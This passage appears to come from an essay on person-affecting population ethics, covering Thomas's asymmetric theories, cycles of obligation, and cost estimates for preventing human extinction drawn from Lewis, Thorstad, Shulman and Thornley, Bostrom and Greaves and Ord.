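2. **An equal number of contingent people on each side:** *b* × (*u* − *v*).
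3. **The surplus people in A:** (*a* − *b*) × *u* if this is negative, and 0 otherwise.

We ought to choose A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. If it is zero, we may choose either. The theory assigns every contingent person in A the same average, so nobody in particular belongs to the surplus.

| A | B | Necessary | Equal number | Surplus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed addition | Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
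| Costly addition | Status quo | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bobby at 100 | Amy at 1 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 |

In "Mixed addition", the three surplus people have a total welfare of 19. Because this total is positive, it does not count, so we may create them or not. If Abel's life were at −30 instead, the surplus would total −10, and we ought not to create the group. In "Costly addition", the surplus of 18 does not count either, but Adam's loss of 1 does, which gives the hard verdict. Choosing between Amy and Bobby leaves no surplus, so Bobby's extra 99 units count in full, which gives the wide verdict.

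### Extending it to risk

Suppose that if we create Eve, she will almost certainly have a welfare level of 100, but there is a minute chance that it will be −1. If we minimise expected complaints, we must not create her, because she has some chance of a complaint if she exists and none if she doesn't. Since every child might have a bad life, the same rule would forbid having children at all.

Thomas avoids this result with three "supervenience principles", which specify when we must treat two choices alike. Each compares what people get under the two options, counting non-existence as a possibility.

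- **Personwise:** two choices are alike if every person faces the same probabilities of each pair of results.
- **Statewise:** two choices are alike if, however the uncertainty turns out, the same number of people face each pair of results, no matter who they are.
- **Scale Invariance:** multiplying the number of people, while keeping the pattern of their interests the same, changes nothing.

Together, these principles determine what a theory must imply about risky choices, given what it implies about choices without risk. Suppose we draw lots in "Mixed addition" to decide who gets the bad life. Whatever the result, there are still two people at 10 and one at −1, so by the statewise principle we must treat the choice as we did before. But each person now has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1, so by the other two principles we must also treat it like creating one person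 with those chances.

In the same way, creating a million people of whom one will be miserable is like having a child with a one-in-a-million chance of misery. So anyone who accepts the principles and thinks it is permissible to have ordinary children can't also hold that a few miserable descendants would make it wrong to continue the human race. I find this a stronger reply to Holtug than Gert's distinction on its own, because it starts from something almost everyone believes.

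Under these principles, the three-term theory keeps its formula but uses expected numbers of people and expected total welfare. The average welfare of contingent people becomes their expected total welfare divided by their expected number. Eve, who has a minute chance of a life at −1, then counts as one surplus person with positive welfare, so we may create her.

Some other results are harder to accept. Suppose we can either give Eve a one-in-three chance of existing, at level 10, or create her for certain at level 9. Roberts thinks we may do either, and Thomas finds this plausible. But the principles tie this choice to "Costly addition", so a hard view requires us to take the one-in-three chance. In another case, one option creates Eve at level 1 if a coin lands heads, and the other creates her at level 10 if it lands tails. The theory requires the second option, even though someone who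 knew how the coin had landed could permissibly choose either.

### Going round in a circle

The asymmetry also makes it hard to rank more than two options. In another of Thomas's cases, the options are:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 100 | – | – |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose "Equal" over "Adam alone", because Adam gains 5 and the new lives are good. We ought to choose "Unequal" over "Equal", because the same people exist and their total rises by 30. But on a hard view we ought to choose "Adam alone" over "Unequal", because Adam gains 5 and we have no duty to create the others. "Ought to choose over" is therefore not transitive, and for every option there is another that we ought to choose instead.

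Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, where majority preferences can form a cycle. A chain of reasons is as strong as its weakest link, and an option is impermissible if some chain from it to another option is stronger than every chain back. The reason to move from "Equal" to "Unequal" has a strength of 30, while the chain back runs through "Adam alone" and has a strength of 5. "Equal" is therefore impermissible, and the other two options are permissible.

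### Improving the future or ensuring that there is one

Thomas applies his theories to three policies. The first is the status quo, under which humanity will probably have a great future with a vast number of flourishing people, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future. The drab future would contain as many people as the great one, but their lives would be barely worth living on average, and some would be bad. The second policy replaces the chance of extinction with a great future, and the third replaces the chance of a drab future with a great one. The second and third policies make present people worse off by the same amount and have the same expected total welfare, which is high enough that, on the total view, either is permissible and the status quo is not.

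The wide, hard theory requires us to improve the drab future, but it ranks preventing extinction below the status quo. Improving the drab future leaves the expected number of people unchanged, so the gain in future people's welfare counts in full and outweighs the burden on present people. Preventing extinction also burdens present people, but the extra good lives do not count in its favour.

All four of Thomas's theories permit improving the drab future and forbid the status quo. The two soft theories also permit preventing extinction, but Thomas thinks it would be hard to adjust the case so that any of the four required preventing extinction. The narrow theories have these implications only because the drab future contains enough bad lives to outweigh the burden on present people. On one variant of the narrow, hard theory, we ought to keep the status quo. In his talk, Thomas concluded that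 a great many views would support work to reduce how many future lives are bad and how bad they are.

Michael St Jules drew a similar conclusion in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that March. He called his asymmetric person-affecting intuitions his biggest doubt about the value of reducing extinction risk. Preventing extinction would save billions of people now alive, but he thought it better to prioritise making future people's lives go well, because there could be far more of them if humanity survives. When William MacAskill raised the non-identity problem, St Jules conceded that on narrow views we would probably not be benefiting those future people, but pointed to wide views and to the reasons we have to prevent bad lives.

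Mogensen, who also took part, argued that neutrality about value undermines even the case for preventing bad lives. His argument uses four outcomes:

| Outcome | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad life | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| Replacement | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Reshuffled | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Bad life plus good life | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

"Replacement" and "Reshuffled" have the same number of people at the same welfare levels, so they are equally good. "Bad life plus good life" has the same people as "Reshuffled" and a higher total, so it is better than both. (Mogensen gave R a welfare of 6 in this outcome, but the argument requires a higher number, since 6 makes the two totals equal.) If "Replacement" were better than "Bad life", then "Bad life plus good life" would be too. But "Bad life plus good life" differs from "Bad life" only by an extra good life, which is no improvement according to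 neutrality. Neutrality therefore implies that "Replacement" is not better than "Bad life", even though it has two good lives in place of a life of suffering. Mogensen finds this absurd and rejects neutrality.

Thomas's theory sensibly implies that we ought to choose "Replacement", by a margin of 4. It can do so because it is about what we ought to choose, and it has already given up transitivity for those judgements. Mogensen said in the discussion that he finds views about obligation much more plausible than the claim that extra happy lives don't make an outcome better. Someone who wants to prioritise preventing bad futures on person-affecting grounds would therefore do better to defend the asymmetry as a claim about what we ought to do.

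Whether we can improve the distant future is a separate matter. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of changing a society's values may fade over time unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that he thinks such an event is quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, since advanced AI, for example, could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

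## How much is preventing human extinction worth on these views?

How much worse extinction is on the total view than on a presentist view depends on how many people would otherwise live after us. In an example from *Longtermism*, an introduction by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, 8 billion people live in each century for the next 500 million years, while Earth stays habitable, for a total of about forty quadrillion. That is 5 million for every person alive now, so on these numbers extinction is about 5 million times worse on the total view.

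This factor assumes that humanity survives the whole 500 million years. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries, weighted by the chance of reaching the end of each, gives *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a constant risk of 1 per cent, this is 99 centuries, so the factor falls from 5 million to about 99. With a risk of 20 per cent, it is only 4. (These factors count people. Those alive today have already lived about half their lives, so counting years of life would roughly double the factors.)

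The model also limits what we can gain by making our own century safer. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, surviving this one secures 100 centuries in expectation, including this one. Removing this century's risk therefore gains 1 per cent of 100, or one century. If the risk is 20 per cent, survival secures only five centuries, and removing this century's risk again gains one. On a presentist view, prevention is worth more when the risk is higher, because more of us would otherwise die. The values that the two views place on prevention are therefore closer when we expect every century to be more dangerous.

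The total view's advantage becomes very large again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in each of the next three centuries and 0.1 per cent in each century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is then worth about 13 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20 per cent forever. Thorstad thinks there is little support for the idea that the risk will fall this far. He also considers futures in which value grows with the square of the number of centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 4.5 times the value of the present century at a constant risk of 20 per cent, but nearly 50,000 times at 0.2 per cent.

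### Saving the people alive today

Even without future generations, extinction would kill billions of people. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated what it would cost to save their remaining years of life:

1. There were 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Each would lose 32.5 years, for a total of 247 billion.
2. The risk of extinction was 1 per cent over the century, or about 1 in 10,000 each year.
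3. Spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, or 1 in a million.

One millionth of 247 billion years of life is 247,000 years, at about $4,050 each. Lewis reported a higher mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000, partly because he treated the reduction in risk as uncertain, between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the existing risk. If those two values were equally likely, a year of life would cost about $8,100 or $2,000, with a mean of about $5,060. Dividing the money by the average number of years saved would give only $3,240. The mean cost is higher because a small reduction in risk raises the cost per year more than a large one lowers it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from uncertainty about the other inputs.

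Lewis also put the expected gain at about 330,000 years of life, which implies a cost of about $3,000 per year of life. This figure is more relevant for someone who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation.

Lewis concluded that preventing extinction, at roughly $10,000 per year of life, compares poorly with the best global health charities but well with additional healthcare spending in rich countries. One commenter put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, at $3,000 to $7,000 or more. If a child saved this way lives another 60 years, each year costs roughly $50 to $120.

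Several commenters thought Lewis had underestimated the risk. One suggested a 1 in 10 chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and supposed that $1 billion of safety research could cut this risk by a hundredth. With 8 billion people at stake, that would cost $125 per life saved. Another pointed out that the same research would also prevent smaller catastrophes, which are much more likely, and would not have been surprised if this made the research ten times as valuable.

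Other objections could reduce the estimate or make it negative. One commenter argued that extinction might also kill vast numbers of farmed and wild animals, and that if their lives are bad on average, the good of ending them could outweigh the harm of our deaths. Lewis answered that he was only testing whether the value of preventing extinction disappears on a popular view of population ethics, not trying to include every moral consideration. The estimate also assumes that death is bad because of the years it takes away. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies would see little value in preventing a painless extinction.

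Lewis noted that a view counting necessary people could also count the victims of an extinction a hundred years from now. A commenter replied that a large project to prevent extinction would change who is later conceived, so hardly anyone beyond those already alive would be necessary. On a wide view such as Meacham's, the deaths could still count, because we could match the victims with different people who would have lived longer if the project had succeeded.

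### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a government should pay for prevention even if it cares only about its own citizens. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk at 17 per cent or more over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. The measures they assess include better vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and AI safety research, and they expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

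Suppose these measures reduce the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, is about $7 million. At that value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. Americans already alive would get about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion, which is more than the measures cost.

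The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a modest judgement and do not derive from data. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

This result is compatible with Lewis's less favourable comparison. Reducing the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is very cheap for a rich government, which routinely pays millions to save a citizen, but expensive for a donor who could buy bed nets instead. Person-affecting views can therefore justify much more public spending on prevention, even if prevention is not the best use of charitable donations.

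Shulman and Thornley also argue that the usual longtermist argument implies policies that voters in a democracy would not support for long. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. They think that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much, and that longtermists should try to persuade people to pay for extra measures such as refuges.

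### When survivors could live for centuries

The estimates so far assume that survivors will live about as long as people do today. But a commenter on Lewis's post recalled an argument from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that extinction could deprive people now alive of billions of years of life. On this argument, even utilitarians with a person-affecting view have enough reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

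The prospect of very long lives can also justify *accepting* a risk of extinction, if the technology that would provide them is itself the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this argument about AI far more capable than people, counting only those who already exist. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

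(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. If they had 60 years left instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. Under his formula, the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is about 32 per cent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, each of whom would have had a 68 per cent chance of surviving a launch, so these deaths would roughly offset the benefit of the lower risk. If the risk started at 20 per cent, it would be best to launch immediately.

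In more detailed models, Bostrom discounts later years of life and assumes that safety research will speed up once a system exists to study. In these models, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years just before full deployment. He says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions" and leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work. He also notes that his 2003 paper shows that, from that perspective, very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

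The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that it lets Bostrom make a case for rushing ahead and, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He adds that many people alive today care about future generations. Even if only existing people matter, their wish for humanity to continue counts if what matters is whether they get what they want, and not just how long and how well they live.

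Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected fraction of people superintelligence would kill, so his simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Either way, people get an average of 42 more years, compared with 40 without superintelligence, but almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the plan, because the plan leaves survivors who could have descendants.

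A defender could say that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, and that the plan distributes its benefits far more unequally. Both differences matter, but the model includes neither. It adds up years of life and ignores who gets them. A person-affecting view doesn't have to do this, so the objection is stronger against Bostrom's simple way of combining people's interests than against person-affecting views in general.

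### Giving some weight to both views

Few people are certain about population ethics. 80,000 Hours is "inclined to reject person-affecting views" but gives them some weight because many people hold something like them. In practice, it favours acting as if we had somewhat greater obligations to people already alive. In one of its arguments, 80,000 Hours imagines that we find a planet of happy, intelligent beings with an asteroid heading towards them. We would want to save them for their own sakes, but it also seems good that their civilisation would continue for many generations.

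The article says that on person-affecting views, we have obligations only to people who are already alive. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have objected that this treats all person-affecting views as presentism, and a note in the current article says that some of them also cover future people who will exist whatever we do. The article's main objection has a similar weakness. It says that if creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, creating someone with a wonderful life must be exactly as good as creating someone whose life is barely worth living. But Broome showed that neutrality cannot mean that creating someone and not creating them are equally good, and a wide view requires us to create the happier of the two people.

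The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends a hybrid of the two approaches. He thinks we have strong reasons to care about particular people who already exist, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring more good lives into the world. This explains why having another child does not make up for letting an existing child drown. It also avoids the conclusion that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. Since the weaker reasons can add up across many lives, Chappell thinks that preventing extinction should still be a very high priority.

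A simple calculation shows how much difference a little weight can make. Suppose that someone has 10 per cent credence in the total view and 90 per cent in a presentist view. Let 1 stand for the value of saving everyone now alive, on which the two views agree. We can then average the value of preventing extinction:

| Future people for each present person | Presentist view | Total view | Average |
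|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 10.9 |
| 5 million | 1 | about 5 million | about 500,000 |

A hybrid view that gave each future life a tenth of the weight of a present one would produce the same averages.

Even a small credence in the total view makes preventing extinction far more valuable than anything else in this comparison if the factor is 5 million, but it might not if the factor is 99. Dividing Lewis's $9,200 by 10.9 gives about $840 for the equivalent of one year of a present person's life, and dividing his implied $3,000 gives about $280. Counting future years instead of future people would roughly halve both figures, but both would still exceed the $50 to $120 for bed nets. So on Lewis's assumptions, the choice between prevention and bed nets depends on both population ethics and how long humanity will last.

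Greaves and Ord develop the general argument in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). They assume that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, weighting the value each theory assigns to an option by our credence in that theory. As the possible future population grows, the stakes grow without limit on the total view but stay the same on a presentist view. A large enough population will therefore make the total view determine which option is best, however small our credence in it.

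In their example, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people living in each century. The present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. On the total view, a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 more generations is worth a tenth of a generation's welfare, while the present generation gives up a thousandth. The net gain is 99 times the sacrifice, so the total view prevails if our credence in it is more than about 1 per cent of our credence in the person-affecting view. But with only 99 future generations, as in Thorstad's model, the gain would be 0.00099 of a generation's welfare, slightly less than the sacrifice, which would then not be worthwhile even on the total view.

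The calculation also requires a common scale for the two theories. Greaves and Ord assume that both give the same value to a benefit for an existing person and differ only in whether they count future people. This seems natural for a presentist view. But we could adjust the scales so that each theory has equal influence when we have equal credence in both. That makes it much harder for the total view to prevail, and Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off" in that case.

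They also leave out theories on which some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others, or on which "better than" is cyclic. This is a serious limit because neutrality leads to the first kind of theory. Thomas's theories are about what we ought to choose, and those judgements can also be cyclic. The argument therefore works best against the simple views that count only present or necessary people, and does not show that the total view would prevail over the more developed alternatives.

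Another approach is to imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. With 10 per cent of the seats, supporters of the total view could not impose enormous sacrifices on everyone else just by pointing to how many future people are at stake. But they could still bargain, conceding other issues in return for spending on preventing extinction. Lewis thinks his estimate strengthens their bargaining position, because delegates with person-affecting views would already regard that spending as good, though not the best use of the money.
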